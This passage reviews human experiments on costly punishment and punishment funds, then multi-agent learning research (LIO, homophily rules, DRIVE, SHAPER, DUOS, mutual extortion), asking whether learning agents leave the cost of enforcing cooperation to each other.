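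The first experiment, with 172 students, compared four rules. The fund could fine only those who contributed little to the public good, fine only those who paid little into the fund, or fine both in either order. Contributions to the public good were high only when the fund first fined those who had paid little into it, then spent what was left on fining low contributors. In the reverse order, the fund ran out of money before it reached the people who weren't supporting it, so support stayed low.

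When a fund fines only those who don't support it, people face a coordination game rather than a public goods game, because everyone giving and nobody giving are both stable. Suppose four people each have 1 token to give or keep, and the fund takes 1 token in fines for each token it receives. Giving is better for each person if the other three give, and keeping is better if at most one of them does. Ozono and colleagues suggest that people supported the fund because it was the safe option, since a full supporter never risked a fine for lack of support.

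The successful rule was expensive. Each person gains 12 tokens if everyone contributes fully, compared with nobody contributing, but fully supporting the fund costs each person 9 tokens, leaving a gain of 3. People also kept paying into the fund after everyone was contributing. Groups that fined non-supporters first earned no more than groups whose rule produced little cooperation. When the fund fined only non-supporters, people paid into it but contributed little to the public good.

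In the second experiment, with 116 other students, each token paid into the fund let it fine free-riders 3 tokens. The order in which the fund fined the two kinds of free-rider then made no difference, because there was enough money to fine both. Under both rules, contributions reached the maximum in every group for part of the game. When the fund fined non-contributors first, contributions stayed at the maximum from the fourth round on.

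None of these groups could choose whether to have a fund. In another experiment that Ozono and colleagues describe, people could move between a fund that fined non-supporters and one that didn't. They tended to choose the more lenient fund, especially at first, so people may avoid the kind of enforcement that would work best.

In 2009 Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl reported experiments in which people first chose whether to join an institution that would punish its own members for not contributing. Those who joined then voted on whether to put it into effect. Many groups did, and cooperation rose. In the coalition models, a few members can profit by acting while others free-ride on them. But people often rejected such partial institutions, and the institutions they accepted usually included everyone. Concern for fairness can explain this, since members who rejected a partial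 institution gave up money to deny outsiders a free ride. Selfish agents would accept the smaller institution if it left them better off, so they might form more institutions than people do, but with more free-riders outside them.

### Punishment that backfires

Some people punish those who contribute. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* summarises a study in which Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues compared students in different cities under the same rules. In Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich, groups quickly began investing together. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial share of participants paid to punish people who had been more generous than they were. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a lower gross domestic product and a weaker rule of law, but students in a few cities don't represent whole countries,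 and a correlation can't show what caused the difference.

Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'antisocial' punishers are one and the same*, found that people's readiness to punish low contributors was unrelated to how altruistic they were. As the title indicates, the same people punish both free-riders and contributors, so someone who pays to enforce cooperation isn't necessarily trying to help the group.

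Experiments with people also give little support to Axelrod's metanorm, which calls for punishing those who fail to punish defectors. In one experiment, participants could punish a second time after seeing how much others had spent on punishing high, average and low contributors. They gave the most severe punishment to those who had targeted high contributors. But they also punished people who had targeted low contributors more than people who hadn't punished anyone, which is the opposite of what the metanorm requires. Contributions and earnings were still higher than with a single round of punishment, perhaps because the second round discouraged people from punishing high contributors.

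Greater power doesn't reliably make punishment work either. When researchers paired strong punishers with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defectors were most likely to start cooperating after their partner had cooperated. Punishment didn't make them more likely to switch, and it sometimes led to more defection and retaliation. The victims who reclaimed stolen money in Diekmann and Przepiorka's experiments faced little risk of retaliation because their groups broke up after every round, but a shaper that stays with the same group could face it.

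Retaliation and the direct costs of punishment can cancel out the benefits of cooperation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis report that groups often earn less when people can punish each other, though earnings tend to rise over time as cooperation grows and people punish less. Gächter and colleagues found that punishment could raise both cooperation and earnings in a 50-round experiment, but Engelmann and Nikiforakis caution that this experiment restricted how people could punish.

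People can sometimes enforce cooperation more cheaply by withholding help. When participants in one study could refuse to help those who hadn't contributed, they spent less on direct punishment, and the punishment they did use was more effective. This supports Panchanathan and Boyd's idea about withholding help, although participants still paid to punish some of the time.

### From people to trained agents

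People punish even when it can't change anyone's behaviour in time to benefit them. *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes an experiment in which participants learned only at the end that others had punished them. People still paid to punish, and the others kept contributing, perhaps because they expected to be punished if they didn't. An agent trained only on its own reward would have no reason to punish under these conditions.

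Anger and a sense of fairness are more likely explanations. In another experiment, each unit spent on punishment took only one unit from the target, so punishers couldn't improve their position relative to the target. Defectors stopped punishing, but cooperators kept paying to punish defectors. People also differ in why they punish, as *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) discusses.

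The amount of punishment in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much shaping a selfish agent would do. Selfish agents might also avoid some of the damage because they don't get angry. They would have no grudge against generous neighbours, though they could still learn to retaliate if retaliating stopped others from punishing them.

Comparisons in which the researchers changed only the payoffs are more likely to carry over to learning agents, because a selfish agent has the same reasons to respond to the payoffs. Leaders punished more when punishing could earn them support, and victims coordinated better when one of them could punish at a lower cost. But Przepiorka and Diekmann leave open whether the lower cost worked as an incentive or merely made one person stand out. An agent that has to learn everyone's costs by trial and error might not notice who stands out.

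The punishment fund also worked partly because people started out willing to support it. In the example with four people and 1 token each, a selfish learner gains by supporting the fund only if the other three already do. Agents that start by acting randomly would often find that supporting it lowers their reward, and they could learn to stop before the fund had enough money to work. If each token took 3 from non-supporters instead of 1, support from two others would be enough, so the agents would be more likely to keep the fund going.

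## Simulations in which agents pay each other incentives

Simulated learners have no anger or sense of fairness unless a designer adds them, so simulations test more cleanly whether self-interest alone keeps an agent paying for cooperation. The results are easiest to interpret when agents influence each other with rewards or fines, because the shaping effort is then the amount an agent gives up.

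### How an agent learns to pay others

Yang and colleagues call their method Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). A LIO agent has an ordinary policy that chooses its moves in the game and an incentive function, a neural network that sets the rewards it gives to other agents.

Training repeats a short cycle. The agents play an episode and hand out gifts as they go. Each recipient then updates its policy as a naive learner would, except that it learns from

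reward from the game + gifts from all other agents.

The agents play a second episode with their updated policies. Each giver then changes its incentive function to increase

its own game reward in the second episode − α × the gifts it made in the first

where α sets how heavily the gifts weigh. To work out whether a larger gift would help, the giver uses the steering term from LOLA's formula, with gifts in place of moves in the game.

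An ordinary learner with an extra "give reward" action would miss this effect, because it learns only from what happens within an episode.

Each LIO agent shapes recipients by anticipating how they will play, but it doesn't try to shape the other payers. It treats the other agents' incentive functions as fixed, so it doesn't consider that paying less might lead another agent to pay more.

Giving also cost agents almost nothing in these experiments. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues set α to 0.0001, so giving the largest possible gift, 2, counted the same as losing a five-thousandth of an apple. In another game, the Escape Room, they gave the cost its own update, with steps a tenth as large as those for the benefit. They left the cost out of the prisoner's dilemma, and out of their proof that two LIO agents end up cooperating there. When giving costs an agent so little, it saves little by leaving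 the giving to others. LIO's successes therefore show that gifts can steer learners, but they are much weaker evidence about who would give if the cost were high.

### The Escape Room and Cleanup

In the Escape Room, a door opens only when enough agents pull a lever. An agent gains 10 for leaving through the open door and loses 1 for pulling the lever. It also loses 1 if it moves when too few agents are at the lever. The episode ends when an agent leaves or after five steps.

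The best possible total is 9 with two agents, one of whom must pull, and 8 with three agents, two of whom must pull. Groups of LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Naive learners stayed where they were or went to the closed door, and ended with negative totals. Naive learners and LOLA agents with an added "give reward" action sometimes escaped, but their results varied widely from run to run. LIO still worked, though more slowly, when the agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

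In a three-agent run that Yang and colleagues show in detail, one agent went to the door and paid the other two to pull the lever. Only the agent at the door gained from the escape, so there was no other beneficiary who could pay instead. Their Cleanup experiments also had only one possible payer, because there were just two agents. One cleaned the river while the other ate nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as agents trained centrally to maximise the joint reward. Second-order free-riding therefore could not appear in any of these games.

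The experiments show that the incentives an agent has to pay can shrink over time. In one version of the Escape Room, only one agent could ever leave, and it paid a naive learner to pull the lever. The puller ended up slightly below zero on average, so the incentives didn't fully cover its loss. Yang and colleagues explain that once the puller had learned to pull the lever and explored less, it often didn't return to staying put even when it was underpaid. Paying incentives may therefore burden the payer less over time than the earlier calculation for the public goods game suggests, but only because the recipient absorbs some of the loss.

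An agent that rewards others can also stop distinguishing useful actions from useless ones once everyone cooperates. Yang and colleagues tested such an agent on scripted partners while it was being trained in Cleanup. Up to episode 35,000, it gave much more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner had stopped missing. Galan and Izquierdo's metanorms failed for a similar reason.

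### Two winners and one bill

With five agents and three lever-pullers, two agents can leave, and a second-order problem becomes possible. Suppose the roles are settled and each puller needs a gift of about 1, so the total bill is 3. The pullers end up near zero whether or not the others escape, so they have no reason to contribute to the bill. If one winner has to pay all of it, each winner's payoffs are:

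| Own choice | Other winner pays | Other winner doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Pay nothing | 10 | 0 |

This is a volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where both winners behave alike, each withholds with probability 0.3, so nobody pays with probability 0.09. The best possible total for the group is 17, so it loses about 1.5 on average. If both winners pay, the group loses nothing, because the pullers receive twice as much. Forgone apples and time spent on training, by contrast, are lost to the whole group.

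In LIO, however, gifts from different agents add up, so the winners can share the payment. Any division that adds up to 3 is an equilibrium, because a winner that gave less would lose 10 to save at most 3. The equilibria include an even split, which leaves each winner with 8.5, and one in which a single winner pays everything. There is no longer a risk that nobody pays, but the winners still have to settle how much each pays.

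LIO's update roughly suggests how they might settle it. Both winners gain the same 10 when the pullers cooperate, so both have the same reason to raise their gifts while the pullers are still learning and the same reason to cut them afterwards. Two winners that started with similar gifts would probably keep contributing similar amounts. If one started out more generous, nothing in the update would make their gifts more equal.

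Yang and colleagues ran the five-agent game, and LIO reached the best total reward. However, their appendix plots only the group's total, which doesn't change when one agent gives reward to another. The plot would look the same whether one winner paid, both did, or neither needed to because the pullers had formed such a strong habit.

### A gradient away from punishing

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, looked directly for second-order free-riding among learning agents. They began with a one-step game for ten agents. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a public good, which all participants share equally. A defector takes a share without paying, and an agent that stays out gets 1. A punisher contributes and also pays k = 0.35 to fine defectors 2. Each agent is a naive learner that adjusts the probabilities of its four choices to raise its own payoff.

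Contributors and punishers pay the same into the public good and take the same share from it, so their payoffs differ only by the cost of fining. Dong and colleagues express this as a difference between two gradients, which measure how strongly a learner's payoff pulls it towards each choice:

pull towards punishing − pull towards merely contributing = −k × Σ θ_j,D

where θ_j,D is the probability that agent j defects and the sum runs over all the other agents. If each of the nine others defects with probability 0.2, the difference is −0.35 × 1.8 = −0.63. In the paper's appendix, the cost of fining is divided by the number of agents, which gives −0.063. The sign is the same, but the size matters for the remedy.

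As in the evolutionary models, agents therefore shift from punishing to contributing without punishing, then to defecting and staying out, and the population keeps cycling through these strategies. Dong and colleagues report that no starting point leads to lasting cooperation. When punishers also fined agents that contributed without punishing, as in Fowler's model, populations in which nearly all agents punished at the start stayed cooperative.

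The claim about starting points looks too strong. Suppose each agent punishes with probability 0.9 and defects with probability 0.1. By the appendix's formulas, defecting then earns 0.81, punishing 1.70 and merely contributing 1.73. Defection dies out long before the 0.03 advantage of merely contributing over punishing can much reduce punishment, and that advantage disappears once there are no defectors. Cooperation unravels from this starting point only if something keeps bringing defectors back. Random exploration does that, so the problem is real for learning agents, but it may act slowly when nearly all agents punish.

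### What a learning-aware agent would add to the sum

The learners in the one-step game consider the immediate cost of fining a defector but not how the fine affects the defector's learning, whereas a shaper would consider both. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues work out the payoff of an agent that looks one learning step ahead, in a version of the game where contributing and punishing are separate decisions and every agent must take part.

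If an agent punishes reliably, each of the nine others takes a learning step that raises its probability of contributing by an extra 0.2β, where β is the learning rate. Each contribution is worth 0.3 to the punisher, so its gain is

9 × 0.2β × 0.3 = 0.54β.

If the others still defect with probability 0.2, fining them costs 0.063. The punisher's gain in the next round exceeds this cost when the learning rate β is above about 0.12, ignoring a small saving from having fewer defectors to fine. At a learning rate of 0.01, the punisher gains only 0.0054 in the next round, but it gains the same amount in every later round if the others' behaviour doesn't revert. The total gain from one round of punishing then exceeds its cost after 12 rounds. Dong and colleagues conclude that the sign of the net gain depends on the learning rate and leave the question open.

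In this calculation, when one agent punishes, another gains slightly more by punishing too, because there are fewer defectors left to fine. Each learning-aware agent therefore has its own reason to punish until the others contribute nearly all the time. The agents can start leaving the punishing to each other only after that, when an extra fine achieves nothing.

Holding the group at that point takes several punishers. A naive learner loses 0.7 by contributing and avoids an expected fine of 0.2 for each reliable punisher among the others, so it gains from contributing only if there are at least four of them. If exactly four agents punish and one stops, the group loses the naive learners' contributions. The naive learners benefit from the punishing without giving up any reward to do it. This resembles the coalitions in the models of joint shaping more than it resembles a volunteer's dilemma.

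### Making agents that act alike pay alike

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose takes its name from homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Their training rule pushes agents that act alike in the game to give alike incentives. Contributors and punishers both contribute, so in the one-step game the rule moves each agent towards whichever of the two choices is more common among the others. It adds or subtracts

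2λ × min(θ_i,C, θ_i,P)

where λ is the strength of the rule, here 0.2, and θ_i,C and θ_i,P are the agent's own probabilities of merely contributing and of punishing. The table shows the net pull towards punishing for an agent that merely contributes with probability 0.3 and punishes with probability 0.5, when the others each defect with probability 0.2.

| More common among the others | Fining cost divided by group size | Fining cost not divided |
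|---|---|---|
| Punishing | +0.057 | −0.51 |
| Merely contributing | −0.183 | −0.75 |

The rule outweighs the temptation to stop punishing at the smaller fining cost but not at the larger one. No mix of the agent's own choices would change that, because the added term can never exceed 0.2. If most of the others contribute without punishing, the rule makes punishing disappear faster. Homophily can therefore preserve punishing when most contributors already do it, but it can't establish it.

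This fits what Dong and colleagues found when they calculated where populations end up. With homophily, some starting points led to stable cooperation, even when they varied each main parameter by 20%. A stronger rule enlarged the cooperative region until it levelled off at about 40% of possible starting points. Outside that region, some populations still cycled forever.

### Tests in Cleanup and Harvest

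Dong and colleagues then moved to longer games, where agents have to learn both how to act and whom to reward or fine. They used Cleanup with three, five and ten agents, and Harvest with ten. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the next episode. The group does best if everyone leaves some apples, even though picking quickly is best for each agent.

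After each move, an agent can reward, fine or ignore every other agent. An incentive changes the recipient's reward by 1 for every 0.1 that the giver spends. Because the giver doesn't fund the whole incentive, steering others takes much less of its own reward than in the earlier public goods example. At this rate, a lone giver in that example would spend only about 0.06 to gain 0.4.

To apply homophily, the researchers group agents by what they did in the last ten steps, such as how much they cleaned or picked. The training rule then nudges the incentives each agent gives towards those given by others in its group.

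Agents with homophily learned stable cooperation within about 5 million steps. LIO did well in Cleanup with three agents but less well in larger groups. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, whose rewards fall when others earn more or less than they do, had unstable results in five-agent Cleanup and failed to cooperate in Harvest.

One run of five-agent Cleanup comes closest to showing second-order free-riding. Between about 2 and 3.3 million steps, one agent learned to reward the cleaners while two others benefited and typically gave nothing. The group's total rose and fell during this time. Later, the agents near the apples started rewarding cleaners and penalizing agents that stood by the waste without cleaning. After 3.9 million steps, three agents picked apples, and all three rewarded the two that cleaned.

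Dong and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time:

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| No homophily | Much lower totals, below every rival method in Cleanup with five and ten agents |
| No homophily, and incentives of any size instead of three fixed options | A further drop in three-agent Cleanup and in Harvest |
| Agents count the incentives they receive when learning what to give | Agents reward each other constantly, whatever they do, and totals fall |

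Without homophily, the rewards to cleaners in three-agent Cleanup rose and fell along with the number of apples. Second-order free-riding would produce this pattern, but so might the way the agents learn to give incentives. The part of each agent that chooses incentives learns from later rewards in the same episode, minus the cost of giving. Recipients learn mostly between episodes, so a giver gets little credit for teaching them. LIO's look-ahead is designed to solve this problem. Without it, an agent might stop paying even if no other agent could pay in its place.

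Homophily could then help just because agents copy a useful habit that one of them has found by chance. None of the three ablations separates the two explanations, but a run in which only one agent could give incentives would. If that agent also stopped paying, free-riding couldn't be the reason.

Even if free-riding did cause the swings, homophily mostly removes the problem by assumption, because the designer adds the rule to every agent's training and it isn't part of what any agent earns. An apple-picker trained without it could stop paying and let the other two pickers reward the cleaners. Dong and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents needn't work out who is cooperating, but this also means agents will copy a habit of giving nothing as readily as a habit of giving.

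None of this is a serious objection for a developer who controls the whole group, since homophily is an easy way to make agents share the cost. But if each agent has its own developer, every developer would rather leave the rule out of its own agent and have the others include it, so the second-order problem moves from the agents to their developers.

### Fixed rules and built-in preferences

Several newer methods avoid the question of who will pay by specifying it in the agents' design. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) starts from LIO's sensitivity to changes in reward. LIO agents cooperated well in the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, but their cooperation deteriorated when the payoffs were rescaled, even though the dilemma was the same. They also lost much of their cooperation in two-player Coin and twelve-player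 Harvest when rewards changed during training.

Their own method, DRIVE, replaces learned gifts with a fixed exchange. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced one. The announcing agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbours adjust theirs in the opposite direction. If a defector gets 0 while its victim averages −3, the victim replies with −3. The defector then learns from a reward of −3 and the victim from 0, which removes the incentive to defect.

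Under this rule, enforcement raises the enforcer's reward, so the victim has no reason to leave it to someone else. A single honest reply can penalise a defector in a large group. But the defector is penalised only because the protocol requires it to lower its own reward. Under the same protocol, a defector that announced nothing and ignored others' announcements would keep its whole gain. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding messages brings no stable advantage, because the agent also loses the benefits of the exchange. They acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation and that the method depends on agents reporting truthfully.

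An outside institution can also subsidise the enforcers. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) studies this in an evolutionary model without learning agents. Rewarding plain cooperators produced no more cooperation than having no institution, but rewarding those who also punish seemed to help if the reward was large enough. Such a subsidy reduces what enforcers give up by punishing, but someone still has to fund the institution.

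Other designers make the agents care about one another. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism with a preference for fairness. In Harvest, its agents kept gathering apples, whereas inequity-averse agents exhausted the supply. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent estimate how well the others are doing from what it would have earned in their place. Their agents make no payments, but the experiments include the five-agent Escape Room and record which agents took the penalty for pulling the lever.

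Naive learners never learned to pull the lever. Several kinds of agents with social preferences did, and some reached the best total of 17. In every group that escaped, the same agents pulled the lever in episode after episode while the others left through the door. In five-agent Cleanup, the most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group of inequality-averse agents shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally, and collected about 12% fewer apples in total.

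These agents gave up reward to produce the public good rather than to steer other agents, so the results bear only indirectly on shaping. But they do show that a group can reach the best possible total even when the same members give up reward every time, so we can't tell from LIO's total of 17 in the five-agent game whether its agents shared the burden.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried to make the agents take turns. They gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated earnings, so that an agent that had been ahead would value further gains less. The agents then shared the work at the lever, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total. The agents could see from the record who had fallen behind, but they had no signal for whose turn it was to pull.

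## Simulations in which several agents shape through their play

It is harder to tell whether one agent is leaving the shaping to another when agents shape through their moves than when they use payments. Payments leave a record of who gave what to whom, but a move that steers a learner is also an ordinary move in the game. Researchers have seldom put several shapers in the same group, and the most direct test is still a short workshop paper by Souly and colleagues.

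### From one shaper to several

The simulations used groups of three to five players, drawn from SHAPER agents and naive learners. In each of four games, the players repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. The results are averages over five runs.

A single SHAPER usually raised group welfare more than a single LOLA agent did, and it exploited its co-players in every three-player game. Its advantage shrank as the group grew, until neither method improved on a group of naive learners. Where the SHAPER couldn't exploit the others, it sometimes accepted a lower reward to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone. A selfish shaper will therefore sometimes make the sacrifice itself, although these runs included no other shaper that could have made it instead.

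Souly and colleagues then replaced more of the naive learners with SHAPERs:

| Game | Payoffs | Group welfare as SHAPERs are added |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A cooperator gives up 1 and adds 2 to every other player's score | Highest when about a third of the players are SHAPERs, then falls |
| Snowdrift | One player is enough to clear a road for everyone, and those who shovel split a fixed cost | Rises |
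| Stag Hunt | Hunting costs 3, and if at least half the group hunts, each hunter adds 6 divided by the group size to everyone's payoff | Doesn't rise |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Cooperating costs 3, and everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate | Doesn't rise |

In groups this small, "about a third" means roughly one SHAPER in three or four players, or two in five. Souly and colleagues attribute the fall beyond that point to a majority of SHAPERs exploiting the remaining naive learners too much. Some arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose every player gets 2 for each other player who cooperates, plus 1 if it defects, and SHAPERs always defect while naive learners always cooperate.

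| SHAPERs among five players | Each SHAPER | Each naive learner | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

The total would be 40 if all five cooperated and 5 if none did. It falls by 7 with each added SHAPER even though the shaping works perfectly, because each SHAPER replaces a cooperator. The SHAPERs earned far more than the naive learners. If they had been leaving the shaping to each other, the naive learners would have gone back to defecting and everyone would have earned about the same. The fall in welfare therefore looks less like free-riding than like the excess shaping that the payoff models predict when shapers have large private gains.

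The arithmetic doesn't explain why one SHAPER can be too few, but proportional tit-for-tat, the fair strategy from the alliance models, might. If the shapers used it here, a naive learner that started cooperating would lose 1 by doing so and gain 2 for each extra act of cooperation it drew from them. By the same calculation as for alliances, the learner benefits only if shapers make up more than a third of the group. In a group of five, it would end up 0.5 worse off with one shaper but 0.33 better off with two. The match with the observed peak may be a coincidence, because the SHAPERs kept much more of the gain than proportional tit-for-tat would allow.

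Snowdrift is a volunteer's dilemma in which volunteers share the work of clearing a road. The group's total payoff is the same however many players shovel, as long as at least one does, so the rise in welfare means the road was clear more often. According to Souly and colleagues, having more SHAPERs made it easier to settle which naive learner would shovel. A SHAPER shapes by refusing to shovel, which also saves it the work. It has no reason to leave the refusing to another SHAPER, so second-order free-riding doesn't arise while there is still a naive learner to shovel.

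### Two shapers and one free place

In the three-player Tragedy of the Commons, two players have to cooperate. When Souly and colleagues put two SHAPERs in this game with one naive learner, one SHAPER cooperated and the other defected. These are the payoffs per round, with A and B as the SHAPERs:

| Who cooperates | A | B | Naive learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and the learner | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
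| A and B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the learner | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

If A and the learner cooperate throughout an episode of 100 choices, A earns 200 points and B earns 500. Neither SHAPER can gain by switching alone, since A would drop from 2 points per choice to 0 and B from 5 to 2. They could each average 3.5 by taking turns, but each would have to give up the better role half the time.

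Both SHAPERs help to steer the learner. If A defected, the learner would lose 3 by cooperating, and if B cooperated, the learner would do better to defect and collect 5. Yet only A gives anything up, while B takes the free-rider role that the learner could have had. In the three-player Stag Hunt, the same division of roles gives the cooperating SHAPER a payoff of 1 and the defecting one a payoff of 4.

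The SHAPERs stopped coordinating when there were more players or more SHAPERs. Souly and colleagues note that the number of cooperators needed matters as well as the group's size. The four-player and five-player commons both need three, so players who choose at random succeed 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

The payoffs may create another difficulty. A naive learner gives up 3 to cooperate and can gain 5, so it benefits only if its own choice decides the outcome more than 60% of the time. In the three-player game, if one SHAPER cooperates and the other defects, the learner's choice always decides the outcome. If two SHAPERs take the same roles in the four-player game, both naive learners have to cooperate to gain the 5. Each learner's choice then matters only when the other cooperates, which happens about half the time at first, so both learn to defect.

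If both SHAPERs cooperated, the group could settle on three cooperators with only one naive learner cooperating. But each SHAPER would then get 2 while the other naive learner got 5. Both SHAPERs have to give up free-riding in the larger group, whereas only one had to in the smaller group. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether this is why coordination failed.

The five-player Stag Hunt has a similar solution. Three hunters would earn 0.6 each and the other two players 3.6 each, three times the payoffs in the earlier example of a stable coalition of three. The SHAPERs' failure in this game suggests that learning agents may not find a stable coalition even when one exists.

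### What the training may hide

Souly and colleagues trained the SHAPERs by an evolutionary method, using a population of 100 candidates. When there were several SHAPERs, each candidate was a whole group of them. Each group played against copies of the same naive learners, and the most successful groups determined the next generation. SHAPERs never played with members of other groups, so each group evolved as a unit.

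This procedure can preserve behaviour that no selfish agent would maintain. In the earlier payoff model, shaping five agents took effort worth 3 and gave each agent 2. If one of two SHAPERs does all the shaping, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2. Their combined gain is 1, compared with zero if neither shapes. Selection on combined reward would therefore favour this pair, even though the lone shaper would do better to stop.

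How much this matters depends on how success is measured. The main text refers to the most successful groups, while the algorithm in the appendix updates each SHAPER's parameters using the trial's reward, and it is unclear whether the SHAPERs pool that reward. If each SHAPER learned only from its own reward, it would again have an incentive to free-ride. Even then, each would always have the same partners, and two SHAPERs could settle into matching roles that would fail with an unfamiliar partner.

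The three-player commons can't distinguish group selection from individual selection, because both predict the same result. When the learner cooperates, the two SHAPER agents' combined payoff is highest if one of them cooperates and the other defects, and that outcome is also stable if both are selfish.

The experiment also doesn't measure shaping effort separately from cooperation. A SHAPER that cooperates in the commons gives up 3 whether it is steering the learner or securing its own 5. Agents can't choose whether to become shapers, because the researchers fixed the number of SHAPERs in each group. The results therefore show how groups fare with a given number of shapers, but not how many agents would choose to shape.

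### How two extortioners come to cooperate

Selfish shapers might share the work without group selection if each could push the others into cooperating. Weis and colleagues studied this in the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1.

Weis and colleagues first trained a sequence model only against fixed strategies. Each strategy was defined by five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The model learned to identify what kind of partner it had during an episode and switch to the best reply. They then froze this model and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen model still adapted within each episode, the new model could steer it, and learned to extort it.

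Suppose the frozen model always cooperates and the new model cooperates in a fraction x of rounds. The new model gets 2 − x and the frozen model gets 2x − 1. The frozen model still does better than under mutual defection as long as x is above one half, so an extortioner can earn up to almost 1.5. In the experiments, extortioners earned about 0.9 with the researchers' own training method and about 1.25 with a standard one.

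Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. Each made its cooperation depend on its partner's, so each could earn more by cooperating more. Cooperation rose within episodes, and training then made the increase last. Two fixed extortionate strategies would have held each other to zero, as in the alliance models, but these agents could escape that outcome because both kept adapting.

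This also explains why cooperation depended on the mixed training pool and broke down when the agents knew whom they faced. An agent that may meet any of thousands of strategies has to keep adapting to its partner, which leaves it open to extortion.

The result is less robust for some agents than for others. With the standard training method, pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tried to reproduce the earlier mixed-pool experiment by Meulemans and colleagues, the source of this account of mutual extortion. Their version learned to shape naive learners but fell far short of the target they had set for the mixed pool. They had to rebuild the method without the original code, so their reconstruction may be at fault.

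### Adding a third player

With three players, a shaper's pressure on one agent also falls on the other, and that other agent benefits too if the target gives in. Neither happens with two players. In the example here, agents A and B can shape, and C is a naive learner. The payoffs are the same as in the multi-player prisoner's dilemma above, where each cooperator gives up 1 and adds 2 to every other player's score.

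Suppose A gets C to cooperate in every round. C loses 1 per round by cooperating, so A has to cooperate in at least half the rounds to make up for it. A then gains 2 from C and gives up 0.5. B gains 2 from C and another 1 from A without doing anything. If A and B shared the task, each would need to cooperate in only a quarter of the rounds. These are the gains per round compared with mutual defection:

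| Who steers C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B together | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

Extortion still benefits A, but B gets twice as much by waiting. The game between the two shapers has become a volunteer's dilemma, even though C gains nothing.

A has some power over B, because B would lose 3 if A stopped and A would lose only 1.5. Mutual extortion might therefore still push them towards sharing the work. But A's threat is hard to interpret. If A stops cooperating in order to pressure B, C loses too and may go back to defecting. If A stops because C defected, B also loses 2 for each round in which A would have cooperated, and B may retaliate although it did nothing to provoke A. The experiments by Weis and colleagues had no third player, so they leave open whether shapers would learn to tell these situations apart.

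### When neither shaper gives way

Lee and colleagues also limited their experiments to two players. In their method, DUOS, a trained neural network serves as the learning rule and changes an agent's behaviour after each match based on the agent's own experience. By the end of 50 matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16%. The experiments in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) are also limited to two players, and pair language-model shapers with naive learners.

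To check whether the DUOS agent's changes in behaviour were responsible, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with the agent using its final behaviour from the first match. The naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds, so the DUOS agent had been steering the learner by changing its own play over time.

Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other in almost every round by the end. But whenever two copies met during training, each received the average of their rewards. Like selecting whole groups, this averaging removes part of the temptation to exploit a partner, so we can't tell whether agents trained only on their own rewards would have cooperated as well.

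The most revealing results for second-order free-riding come from Chicken. Both players get 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, they crash and get 0. Each player would therefore rather have the other swerve, but swerving is better than crashing. The table gives the average reward per round:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
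| SHAPER and a naive learner | 3.92 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| SHAPER and M-FOS | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| SHAPER and DUOS | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Two DUOS agents | 2.92 | 2.92 |

In Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS forced naive learners to swerve almost every time, but when they met each other, neither gave way and both earned less than the naive learners had. Lee and colleagues suggest that these shapers had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. The DUOS agents, which had learned their rule in the prisoner's dilemma and never trained on Chicken, cooperated with each other but wouldn't yield to SHAPER either.

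This suggests a limit to the Snowdrift result, in which more SHAPERs helped when they could leave the shovelling to a naive learner. In a group made up only of shapers that had trained on naive learners, each might keep refusing to shovel and the road could stay blocked. The agents in Chicken are disputing who gives way rather than who shapes a third party, but the habit of holding out would harm them in either dispute.

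### Larger groups of apple-pickers and companies

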